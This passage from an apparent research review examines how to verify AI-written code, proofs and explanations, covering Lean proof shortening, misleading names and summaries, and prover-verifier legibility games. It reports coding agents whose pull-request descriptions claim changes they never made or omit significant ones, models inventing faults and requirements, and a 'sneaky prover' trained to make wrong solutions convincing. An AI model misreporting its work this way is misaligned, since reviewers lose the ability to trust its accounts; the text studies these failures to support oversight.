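Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03), and the researchers didn't correct for testing several outcomes. The two groups understood the purpose of the change equally well. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Reviewers with two pull requests opened more of the surrounding code, which the researchers think made them more accurate. *AtomicCommitBench* wrongly cites the experiment as evidence that splitting reduces this kind of searching.

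An earlier study by Tao and Kim had more encouraging results. Di Biase and colleagues report that its student participants did better on review tasks when changes were split, and took about as long. Together, the two studies suggest that splitting does no harm and may prevent some mistaken objections, but they are weak evidence that it helps reviewers find more bugs.

The Java change was only about 100 lines long. Splitting may help more with the larger patches that agents write, because a reviewer has more to keep in mind, but neither study tested that. Splitting also doesn't make the code itself easier to read, so the dense booking function would be just as hard to follow in its own commit.

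### Shortening proofs in Lean

People usually write a Lean proof as a series of tactics, which are commands such as `linarith`, meaning roughly "derive this from the linear equations and inequalities we already have". Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof, called the proof term, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step of it. Because the kernel checks only the proof term, a model can freely replace the tactics as long as the new ones also produce a valid proof of the same theorem.

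It matters that the kernel does the checking. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) found that a tool for interacting with Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they rechecked all of their prover's results as standalone Lean code. Their prover also simplifies its own proofs by removing one step at a time and keeping the shorter version if it still works. In one training run, this shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

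Many provers need more help than that, because their training rewards them only for being correct. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, cite a proof of one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that runs to 4,357 lines, 16 times the length of the same argument in ordinary mathematical prose. They trained a small model with seven billion parameters to shorten such proofs. No collection of long proofs paired with short ones existed, so they had the model make its own, starting from 145,000 theorems that another model had proved. Each of three rounds went as follows:

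1. The model writes four simplified versions of each proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid proof becomes the starting point for the next round.
3. The model trains on the pairs in which the new proof is at least 20% shorter than the old one.

A second version of the model also went through reinforcement learning. Its reward for a valid proof was the fraction of the length it had removed, and it received no reward for an invalid or longer proof.

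To shorten a new proof, a simple program first deletes tactics that do nothing. The model then writes a batch of candidates, Lean checks them, and the model starts the next round from the shortest valid one. Length is the number of tokens (words and symbols) in the Lean text, ignoring comments. The main experiment used six rounds of 64 candidates and two of 1,024, or 2,432 candidates for each proof. The olympiad proofs got about ten times as many.

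| Source of the proofs | Number of proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (school olympiads and undergraduate courses) | 194 | 334 | 75 | 87% |
| PutnamBench (a university competition) | 75 | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 4 | about 22,700 | about 11,700 | 49% |

The final column gives every proof equal weight, and short proofs shrank by the largest percentages, so the total length of the miniF2F proofs fell by less, about 78%. The longest olympiad proof still had more than 20,000 tokens afterwards, far too many to read comfortably.

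In a test with 64 attempts per proof, 37% of the model's attempts on miniF2F and 73% of those on PutnamBench were invalid. Lean rejected every invalid attempt, so they wasted computing time but did no other harm. When Gu and colleagues had another model repair the invalid attempts, most of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals.

### Whether a shorter proof is clearer

One of the miniF2F problems gives three equations:

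3*a* + *b* + *c* = −3

*a* + 3*b* + *c* = 9

*a* + *b* + 3*c* = 19

The task is to prove that *abc* = −56. The original proof, 214 tokens long, shows that *b* = *a* + 6 and *c* = *a* + 11, uses these to get *a* = −4, then finds *b* = 2 and *c* = 7 and multiplies. A school pupil could follow it. The shortened proof has 11 tokens:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
```

It gives the value of *a* and leaves the rest to automation. A reader can quickly see that the problem is routine, but has to work out *b* and *c* without help.

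Shortening clearly helped in another example, a theorem that the *n*th term of a certain sequence is always *n*! + 2ⁿ. The original proof stated this claim three times, one inside another, before proving it. The new version omits the repetition and proves the claim with three starting values and one general step, which reduces the length from 320 tokens to 34.

A shorter proof can also take longer to check. One original proof had up to 71 cases and used a quick test to eliminate 69 of them before running a slower search on the rest. The model deleted the quick test, so Lean had to run the slower search on every case. Another shortened proof took more than ten times as long to check as its original. When Gu and colleagues optimised for a measure of checking time instead of length, the proofs were faster to check and only somewhat longer.

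*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, October 2026) presents a way to examine which parts of a proof make it longer than necessary. The study compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, the main Lean library, which human contributors wrote and reviewed. Because mathlib is unusually polished, the study also included two human research efforts. Aryal measured the proof terms that the kernel checks, whereas Gu and colleagues measured the text. A single word of text, such as `nlinarith`, may expand into a very large proof term.

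Much of the analysis concerns intermediate claims, such as *b* = *a* + 6 in the algebra problem. Suppose the proof of a claim takes *s* steps and the main argument uses the claim *u* times. Without the claim, those *s* steps would appear *u* times. Stating it once shortens the whole proof only if

(*u* − 1) × *s* > *u* + 1

A claim that has a ten-step proof and is used three times passes, because 20 is more than 4, but a claim used only once never passes, because the left side is zero.

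| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs made longer by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of the possible saving achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same share, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

The possible saving is how much shorter a proof could be if its author named every repeated piece worth naming. OpenAI's proofs state many claims that don't shorten the proof, and they also repeat pieces that would have been worth proving once and reusing. The third row matters because automation fills proof terms with repetition that no author could have avoided. The gap is smaller in that row, but it doesn't disappear.

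The figures for mathlib suggest that length is a poor measure of a proof's clarity. About three-quarters of its intermediate claims are used only once, so they organise a proof without shortening it. A model that aimed only to make the proof term smaller would delete all of these claims, though many are presumably there to show the reader where the argument is going.

Shortening a proof therefore probably makes it clearer when it removes repetition or steps that do nothing, but may make it harder to follow when it removes text that guides the reader or replaces explicit steps with automation. The 87% reduction on miniF2F includes all of these kinds of change. Neither study had people read the proofs, so we don't know how often the shorter version is easier to understand.

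### What the kernel doesn't check

The kernel can't check whether a theorem or a program's specification expresses what its author meant. For example, if the booking function's specification required only that no two bookings in the output overlap, a function that always returned an empty list would meet it.

This also happens in serious mathematics. Aryal describes a dispute from October 2026 about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued that parts of the written proof didn't match the Lean version. In one place, the written proof needed an estimate with four additional derivatives, but the Lean result it cited used five. They objected to the mismatch and treated the correctness of the written argument as a separate question.

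Shortening a proof doesn't affect this problem, because the theorem stays the same. Readers who only want to know whether to trust a result can skip the proof and study the statement and the definitions it relies on. In another release of AI-written results, Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the material the kernel had checked. A readable proof is more useful to someone who wants to know why the theorem is true or has to maintain the proof when the library changes.

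### What ordinary code lacks

A rewrite of ordinary code changes the files, so comparing them byte by byte can't show that the program still works. There is also usually no complete statement of what the code must do. Any valid proof of a Lean theorem can replace another, but replacing a function is riskier because other programs may depend on almost anything it does, including its speed and whether it returns a tuple or a list. A proof that the old and new programs are equivalent can check a rewrite exactly, but so far such proofs are possible only for a narrow range of code.

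ProofOptimizer generates thousands of candidates and keeps the shortest, a method that is risky to copy without an exact check. Suppose a model wrote 2,432 versions of a function and a program kept the shortest one that passed the tests. A version that leaves out a check for empty input is shorter, and it passes if no test uses an empty input. Choosing the shortest version favours those with something missing, so it could easily let through more faulty rewrites than the decompiler study found.

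A program can check some edits to ordinary code almost exactly. If an edit changes only spacing and line breaks, a program can parse both versions and confirm that they have the same structure. If an edit moves a function to another file, a program can confirm that the function's text is unchanged, though tests are still needed to check that references to it resolve. An agent can put such edits in separate commits, which leaves the reviewer more time for the edits that a program can't check.

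## Names, comments and explanations that misdescribe code

New names, comments and explanations don't change what a program does, so running it won't reveal that one of them is misleading. A reviewer may read a convincing description of sound code and approve code that does something else.

### Three errors about one function

This function is meant to tell whether a room is free between two hours:

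```python
def is_free(bookings, start, end):
    for booked_start, booked_end in bookings:
        if start < booked_end and end > booked_start:
            return False
        return True
```

The last line is indented one level too far, so the function returns after checking only the first booking. For a room with bookings at (9, 10) and (11, 12), it reports that 11 to 12 is free. If a room has no bookings, the loop never runs and the function returns `None`. In a condition, `None` counts as false, so an empty room appears to be taken.

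A model could misdescribe this function in three ways:

| Error | Description | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim | "A booking that ends at 10 blocks a request that starts at 10" | The comparisons are strict, so the function allows back-to-back bookings |
| An omission that matters | "Returns False if the request overlaps the first booking, and True if it doesn't overlap it" | Every word is true, but the reader doesn't learn that an empty room looks taken |
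| Intent in place of behaviour | "Checks the request against every booking and returns True if the room is free" | This is what the function was meant to do |

The description of intent is also false, but the error is harder to notice because the description fits the function's name and the reader's expectations. The description can still help a reviewer who reads it beside the code, since having just read "every booking" they may notice that the loop stops early, but a reviewer who reads only the description will approve the bug.

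A model's comment on code can be plainly wrong. *HalluJudge* (2026) gives the example of a review comment that warned of SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input, in a change that didn't touch any SQL. A description can also do harm by leaving something out. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a malicious 2018 commit to event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. The commit message described a routine update, but the commit added a dependency that stole the keys to Bitcoin wallets, and nobody noticed for months.

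### Why a wrong name survives

The name `is_free` describes what the function is meant to do. A model that tidies the function will probably keep the name. Keeping names is usually right, because they contain information that the operations don't, such as that the numbers are hours. But a model can't easily tell a wrong name from a project-specific term, so it may keep both.

Decompiled code has no original names, so the model has to guess them. *Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes a way to score these guesses. The method splits each name into words and combines the share of guessed words that appear in the original name (*P*) with the share of original words that appear in the guess (*R*).

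score = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the original name was `merge_bookings`, the guess `merge_reservations` scores 0.5 and `combine_reservations` scores 0, although both are good names. Koller and Schmidt therefore call the score a lower bound on how much meaning the model recovered. The score can also be too high, since `split_bookings` also gets 0.5 but would mislead readers.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, studied code that already contained wrong names. When asked to make two scrambled JavaScript programs readable, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong names in all 13 runs that used the basic request. Yet in 15 of 17 runs on one of the programs, its comments or prose described the operation correctly, contradicting the names in the same output.

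Telling the model to check the names made no difference in nine further runs. When asked for a fresh implementation instead, it kept wrong names in at most one run in five. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model may treat the original task as a kind of translation, with the existing names as the source text. But a fresh implementation is a much bigger rewrite, so a team that asks for one has to check its behaviour more thoroughly.

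This small case study covered two programs and mainly one model. One author designed the inputs and judged the comments, knowing which names were wrong. The model corrected wrong names in every exploratory test on readable code, so the problem may be rarer in ordinary review. Still, a comment that contradicts the name beside it is easy to spot, and a reviewer who sees one should check the code to see which is right.

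### How often summaries are wrong

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues tested whether a model's summaries describe the code it was given or the usual version of that code. They asked the model to explain a program in plain English, made a small edit that changed the program's behaviour, and asked again in a fresh session. A person then compared the two summaries, and the model failed if that person could not identify the edit from them.

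One program used a heap, which keeps its smallest item first. The edit made the `get_min` function return the last item instead, but GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. In another program, the edit removed the value from a `return` statement. Neither summary mentioned that value, so this was an omission. Text inside the program could also mislead the model. After one edit, a function printed the contents of customers' shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 reported that it printed wallet balances.

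The main comparison used 50 human-written programs, with three edits to each. The table gives the percentage of edits that showed up in the summaries.

| Edit | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement removed, repeated or moved | 46 | 76 |
| An operator changed | 44 | 88 |
| A value changed | 58 | 92 |
| All edits | 49 | 85 |

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 edits. A short summary can reasonably leave out some details, so the share of its summaries that contained a false statement may be lower than 15%. But the test used mostly single functions. In an earlier test on programs written largely by GPT-4, GPT-4's results fell from 76.5% for single functions to 17.3% for multithreaded programs. Khatib and colleagues didn't repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

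In nearly half of the cases where GPT-5.2 detected an edit, it described the code as wrong, with words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Many of the programs follow well-known algorithms, and the researchers suggest that the model may be detecting differences from the standard version. A project's own booking rules have no standard version, so a mistake in them may be harder for a model to detect.

Altering the code can also make summaries much worse. *Hallucinations in LLM based Code Summarization Unveiling Detection and Mitigation* describes alterations that raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's summaries with invented content from 17% to 97%. The 97% is close to a worst case, because this is a small model from 2024 and the researchers chose the alterations to trigger such errors.

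Error rates vary widely between studies, partly because the studies count different things. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model read two projects and listed 114 requirements that their code supposedly met. A person found that the code didn't meet seven of them (6.1%), six in a student project and one in Mattermost, a mature messaging program. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which asked models 15 questions about code, an average of 58.3% of answers contained something invented. OpenAI's o3, one of the better models overall, invented something in 10 of its 15 answers.

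The 6.1% counts single claims, while the 58.3% counts whole answers. If each claim has a chance *q* of being false, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer with *k* claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* at 6% and ten claims, the formula gives 46%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the formula doesn't fully reconcile their results, but it shows that a long explanation can easily contain an error even if nearly all its sentences are true.

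A shorter answer isn't necessarily safer. In *RubberDuckBench*, the models with the fewest inventions scored relatively poorly because they left out too much, except for Grok 4, which invented something in six answers and had the best overall score. A team that pushes a model to make fewer false claims should therefore check whether it also leaves out more.

### Descriptions of agents' pull requests

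An agent usually describes its own pull request, and many reviewers read that description before the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents. A program scored how well each description matched the change:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

Scope reflects whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. Files reflects whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed, and task reflects whether its wording suits the type of work. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 (1.7%).

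The true rate of serious mismatches is probably somewhat higher. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, the program found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 74% of those it flagged were real. Correcting for both gives a rough estimate of 2.4%, because the 600 weren't a random sample. More importantly, the score can't detect false claims about behaviour. A description that falsely said `is_free` checks every booking would pass if it had a suitable length and mentioned the right files.

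The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent claimed changes that it hadn't made, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. Another 18.8% were placeholders or generic text. For refactorings, omission was the most common problem, at 40.5%. Omissions are the more worrying error in refactorings because a reviewer who believes that a change only tidies the code may not look for new behaviour.

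The mismatch rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Maintainers merged 3.4% of Copilot's mismatched pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its other pull requests. Some of the mismatched ones may have been unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Such cases are easy to catch, but across all five agents, maintainers merged 115 of the 406 serious mismatches.

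### Finding a fault and explaining it

A reviewer may also ask a model what is wrong with a piece of code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, studied whether models reject faulty code for the right reason. They took over 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked five models, which couldn't run anything, whether the code met the task's description. When a model rightly rejected a buggy solution, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the bug's known type and symptom.

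Explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. Jin and Chen conclude that models are good at describing what goes wrong but much less reliable at explaining why.

An example in the paper suggests that the lower figure understates the model's performance. A function that counts digits should keep dividing a number by ten until it reaches 0, but the buggy version stops at 12. The model quoted the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, but its answer counted as a mismatch because it called the problem "missing logic" and the official label was "value misuse". A programmer could have fixed the bug from that explanation. The symptom figure probably overstates the model's performance, because the symptom is often just "incorrect output", which almost any reason for rejecting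 code implies.

A bigger problem is that models explain faults that don't exist. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions in one benchmark when asked for only a yes or no, but 73.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. Across all the models, nearly half of the reasons for rejecting correct code were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an input that would show the error. Another 14% were requirements that the model had made up.

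If a model claims that code is faulty and proposes a fix, the claim can be tested. Jin and Chen ran the original and fixed versions on the same tests, including extra ones that GPT-4o wrote from the task's description. If both versions passed and behaved alike, they treated the supposed fault as imaginary and accepted the original code. On that benchmark, this cut the average share of correct solutions that were rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%. The share of buggy solutions that were accepted rose slightly for most models, because the tests missed some bugs.

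### Asking another model

The easiest way to check a description is to give it to another model with the code and ask whether the two match. Early results were poor. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, found errors in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments on 180 Java methods. They then tried nine automatic techniques on comments by GPT-3, including asking the model itself whether the comment fitted the code. None reliably separated accurate comments from inaccurate ones.

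Zhang and colleagues tested whether six newer open models could detect inaccurate commit messages. They had other models turn accurate messages into inaccurate ones in seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, leaving out a significant change or giving the wrong purpose. On average, the six models caught 86% of the inaccurate messages but accepted only 64% of the accurate ones. The models did worst on messages that gave the wrong purpose.

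Those rates would make the models' warnings hard to use in practice. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages are seriously wrong, close to the rate for agents' pull requests. The models would flag about 17 of them, along with about 355 accurate messages, so only one warning in 22 would be justified. Reviewers would soon ignore the warnings. Stronger models should do better, but while errors are this rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false warnings than justified ones.

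### Turning an explanation into logic

Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, present a method that leaves the final judgement to a logic program. An explanation is sound if two things hold:

1. The code really has the properties that the model claims.
2. Those properties are enough to justify the model's conclusion.

A small program, adapted from one of their examples, shows the idea. The question is whether it ever passes a number other than zero to `output`:

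```c
1  int guests = 4;
2  int spare = 0;
3  int copy = spare;
4  output(copy);
5  output(guests);
```

The method works as follows:

1. An agent reads the code, answers the question and explains its answer.
2. A model rewrites the explanation as facts in Datalog, a simple logic language, using a fixed vocabulary. Here the facts include `defNonZero("guests", 1)`, meaning that line 1 gives `guests` a value other than zero, and `outputFn("guests", 5)`, meaning that line 5 passes `guests` to `output`.
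3. A model repeats the extraction several times, because it often leaves facts out, and a program combines the results.
4. A logic engine applies general rules to the facts. One rule is that a copy of a zero variable is also zero. Another is that the program is unsafe if it passes a non-zero variable to `output`. From the two facts above, the engine concludes that line 5 is unsafe.

This checks only whether the conclusion follows from the claims. If the model had mistakenly recorded that `guests` was zero, the engine would have declared the program safe. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, could check many of the claims themselves. For `is_free`, it could refute the claim about every booking by showing that each path through the loop ends in a `return`. Sistla and colleagues describe this step but leave it to future work.

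The method was tested on 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. An agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The engine confirmed 18 of the 88 after one extraction and 36 after five. It never confirmed an invalid explanation, but it gave no verdict on the other 52 valid ones, so a missing confirmation is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong.

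A second experiment asked whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent, the same question that arises about a readable rewrite. The agent was wrong about eight pairs:

| | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Agent right, engine agreed | 9 |
| Agent right, engine disagreed | 3 |
| Agent wrong, engine disagreed | 6 |
| Agent wrong, engine agreed | 2 |

In one of the six errors that the engine caught, the two programs searched text for a character. One checked `str[i] != 0 && i < len` and the other checked the same conditions in reverse order. The agent called them equivalent, but C evaluates the left side first, so if the search starts beyond the end of the text, only the first version reads memory that it shouldn't.

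The engine accepted three of the eight equivalent pairs and none of the 12 that differed, so its only mistakes were failing to accept equivalent pairs. A tool that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors. The three correct acceptances are therefore better evidence that the method works, but three is very few. The researchers also picked 15 of the 20 pairs to suit the method.

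One of the pairs that the engine wrongly rejected replaced a `switch` statement with a chain of `if` and `else`, which is a typical edit for readability. The engine also treats functions with different names as different functions unless it has information showing that they are the same. This let it catch an unjustified assumption that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` were opposites, but could also lead it to reject harmless renames.

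### Turning an explanation into tests

A claim about behaviour can also be turned into a test. Kang, Milliken and Yoo had a model write tests from a comment alone and ran them on the code. According to one comment, a method raised an error when a certain number wasn't positive, but the method returned a special value meaning "not a number", so a test that expects the error will fail. Accurate comments led to clearly more passing tests than comments that misdescribed behaviour, while nine earlier techniques had shown no reliable difference between the two.

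For `is_free`, the description of intent could become a property-based test, which states a general rule and lets a program try many inputs:

```python
@given(lists(slots), slots)
def test_every_booking_counts(bookings, request):
    start, end = request
    clash = any(start < e and end > s for s, e in bookings)
    assert is_free(bookings, start, end) == (not clash)
```

Here `slots` generates pairs of start and end hours. The test fails for a room with no bookings, or one where only a later booking overlaps the request. The failure shows that the description and the code disagree, but somebody has to decide which is wrong, and in this case it is the code. Turning a description of intent into a test can therefore expose a bug that the description would have hidden from a reader.

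Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, use property-based tests to explain bugs. Their tool starts from a written bug report and produces three conditions, which for the indentation fault in `is_free` might be:

- **Input:** the request overlaps a later booking but not the first.
- **Infection:** when the program reaches `return True`, some booking in the list overlaps the request.
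- **Output:** the function returns `True`.

The input and output conditions form a claim written {*I*} *P* {*O*}, which means that if *I* holds before program *P* runs, and *P* finishes, then *O* holds afterwards. The infection condition describes the faulty state in between.

An agent lists inputs that should trigger the bug and then generalises them into a property-based test, which the tool runs on the faulty program. The agent rewrites the test if some inputs fail for an unrelated reason, and narrows the input condition if some don't fail at all. Another agent finds the relevant lines and proposes infection conditions. The tool keeps a condition only if it holds for the inputs that trigger the bug and not for other tests.

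With GPT-5 mini, AutoCodeSherpa produced tests for 433 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Both conditions were correct in 318 of these (73.4%). Only 51.6% of the first drafts were correct, so running and revising the tests made a large difference. The revisions fixed 83 tests and made two correct ones wrong. The tool discarded 44 tests, 35 of which were wrong. With two other models, it produced tests for fewer issues, but a similar share were correct.

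Output conditions were wrong more often than input conditions (21.0% compared with 14.3%). Bug reports often describe what went wrong but not what should have happened, so the model has to guess the intended result, and running the faulty program can't correct that guess.

The researchers also used the tests to judge 396 patches by another agent, 151 of them correct:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
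|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 132 | 19 |
| Incorrect patches | 140 | 105 |

A failure is fairly strong evidence that a patch is wrong, since 85% of the patches that failed were wrong. Barely half of the patches that passed were right, compared with 38% of all the patches, so a pass is weak evidence that a patch is right. In 53 of the 140 incorrect patches that passed, the test only checked that the program no longer raised an error. In another 51, the bug report didn't fully describe the correct behaviour.

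An executable explanation can also miss the cause of a bug. One Django bug report concerned a function called `urlize`, but Django has two functions with that name, and one just calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa's conditions described the caller. These conditions held whenever the bug occurred, but a developer who followed them would have started in the wrong file.

### Checking one claim at a time

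Explanations have an advantage over rewrites because the original code stays in place and the reviewer can check each claim against it. The reviewer can also limit the check to the two or three claims that the decision depends on. For example, a single call with a second booking is enough to refute the claim that `is_free` checks every booking.

The advantage shrinks as the number of claims grows. If an explanation of a 30-line function contains ten claims and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer could probably have read the function in less time. Software can do some of the checking, and AutoCodeSherpa cost only about a dollar per issue, but someone still has to judge whether a generated test matches the claim it is meant to check.

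The prompt can make a model's explanation easier to check. Jin and Chen suggest that a model rejecting code should have to cite the exact requirement the code violates and give an input that shows the fault. Prompts for explanations in general could likewise ask the model to support each claim about behaviour with the relevant lines and a call that demonstrates it. A reviewer can then run the call instead of devising one, though even a well-chosen example doesn't prove a claim about every input.

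None of this helps much with omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to check. A reviewer can ask what the function does with an empty list, for example, but only if they think of that case. Comparing the code with a list of common special cases would catch some omissions, including this one, but not those specific to the project.

Reviewers also can't check a claim about what code is meant to do if the code doesn't contain that information. Kang, Milliken and Yoo examined a model's comment on a method that sets how a program compresses files. According to the model's comment, the method accepted any option from a certain list, but according to the developers' own comment, it accepted only four of them. Nothing in the method or its class revealed that limit, so a model given the whole class could have made the same mistake, and the reviewer would have had to ask the developers.

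## Training a model to translate solutions into a checkable form

Most of the rewrites and explanations described so far came from general-purpose models prompted to be clear. Researchers can also train a model for this task, rewarding it when a weaker verifier can tell from its output whether an answer is right. They have mostly tried this on school mathematics, where each problem has one known answer.

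### The prover-verifier game

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a GPT-4-family model solely for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

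To prevent this, the researchers trained models in a game with three roles:

- The helpful prover tries to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept.
- The sneaky prover tries to write a wrong solution that the verifier will accept.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, estimates how likely each solution is to be correct.

The two provers are the same model with different prompts. In each round, the verifier trains on solutions from earlier provers, and the provers then train against the new verifier. The verifier gradually gets harder to fool, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that a careful but weak reader can follow.

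One late sneaky solution concerns two flatmates who have 1,150 square feet to paint. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounds up to four gallons and arrives at $100 each. The rest of the working is sound.

Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. They also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people and a flawed design. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

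Training for legibility made the model less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suspected that the model did worse because it had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested having a second model turn the first one's rough working into a clear solution, but left that to future work.

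### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee tried it. Their decoupled game has four participants:

- The solver, *s*, trains only to get correct answers and then stays fixed.
- The faithful translator, *τ*, rewrites the solver's solution clearly and keeps its answer.
- The sneaky translator, *τ′*, sees the solver's solution and the true answer, and writes a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
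- The verifier, *v*, reads a problem and a solution and gives a score from 0 to 1.

Let *x* be a problem and *s* the solver's solution to it. Kim and Lee want three properties to hold for every problem:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *τ*(*s*) has the same final answer as *s* |
| Completeness | If *τ*(*s*) has the correct answer, then *v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*)) = 1 |
| Soundness | If any solution *z* has a wrong answer, then *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 |

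In the original game, completeness also required the prover to be right every time. Kim and Lee dropped that condition because a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and wrong answers to others.

The verifier's reward is

*R*ᵥ = −½ E[ℓ(*v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*)), *c*(*τ*(*s*))) + ℓ(*v*(*x*, *τ′*(*s*, *y*)), *c*(*τ′*(*s*, *y*)))]

where *y* is the true answer, *c* is 1 for a solution with the correct answer and 0 for any other, and E means the average over problems. The penalty ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score equals *c*. The verifier therefore does best by giving 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every wrong one.

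The translators share a reward:

*R*ₜ = ½ E[*r*(*v*(*x*, *τ*(*s*)), *f*) + *r*(*v*(*x*, *τ′*(*s*, *y*)), 1 − *c*(*τ′*(*s*, *y*)))]

*f* is 1 if the faithful translator kept the solver's answer and 0 if it didn't. The second argument of *r* indicates whether a translator did its job, which for the sneaky translator means reaching a wrong answer. A translator always gets a higher reward for doing its job than for failing, however convincing its text is. When it does its job, a higher verifier score increases the reward.

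### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee's theorem assumes that the verifier commits to a way of scoring and the translators then respond as well as they can. A Stackelberg equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing strategy under these rules. At every Stackelberg equilibrium, the translator is faithful and both completeness and soundness hold. Conversely, any verifier and translator with all three properties form an equilibrium with a suitable sneaky translator.

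The proof starts from an equilibrium. A verifier that scored every solution perfectly would pay no penalty, so a verifier that chooses first won't accept any penalty either. Breaking any of the properties then leads to a contradiction:

1. If completeness failed, some correct translation would score below 1, and the verifier would pay a penalty.
2. If soundness failed, some wrong solution would score above 0, and the sneaky translator could earn more by submitting it.
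3. If faithfulness failed, the translator could earn more by switching to the solver's answer.

Conversely, if all three properties hold, the verifier incurs no penalty. The sneaky translator can't gain anything, because every wrong solution scores 0. The faithful translator scores 1 when the solver is right and 0 when it is wrong, which is the best that soundness allows.

None of this guarantees that the translation is easy to read. Suppose the verifier can solve every problem unaided and the translator copies the solver's text. The copy is faithful, and the verifier accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones however messy the working is, so this is also an equilibrium. Training can only improve clarity if the verifier needs the working to judge the answer. The proof doesn't cover that case because it assumes a perfect verifier is available.

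### The reward used in training

The theorem's reward has an unwelcome side effect. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator earns more by making the wrong answer convincing. Kim and Lee therefore changed the rule for the experiment. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and a program rescales the verifier's scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. With made-up scores, four faithful versions would earn the following:

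| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled score | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Reward if the solver is right | 1.2 | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| Reward if the solver is wrong | −1.2 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |

A version that changes the solver's answer gets −2 regardless of its score. When the solver is wrong, a very convincing version loses reward, but one that is less convincing than average loses more, so the translator does best by staying just above the average. The new rule therefore weakens the incentive to make wrong answers convincing but doesn't remove it.

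### The experiment

Kim and Lee used small, old models, with Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained the models over eight rounds on about 16,000 school mathematics problems, half of them reserved for the verifier. They then tested accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
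| Trained solver followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained in a version of the original game | 22.3% |

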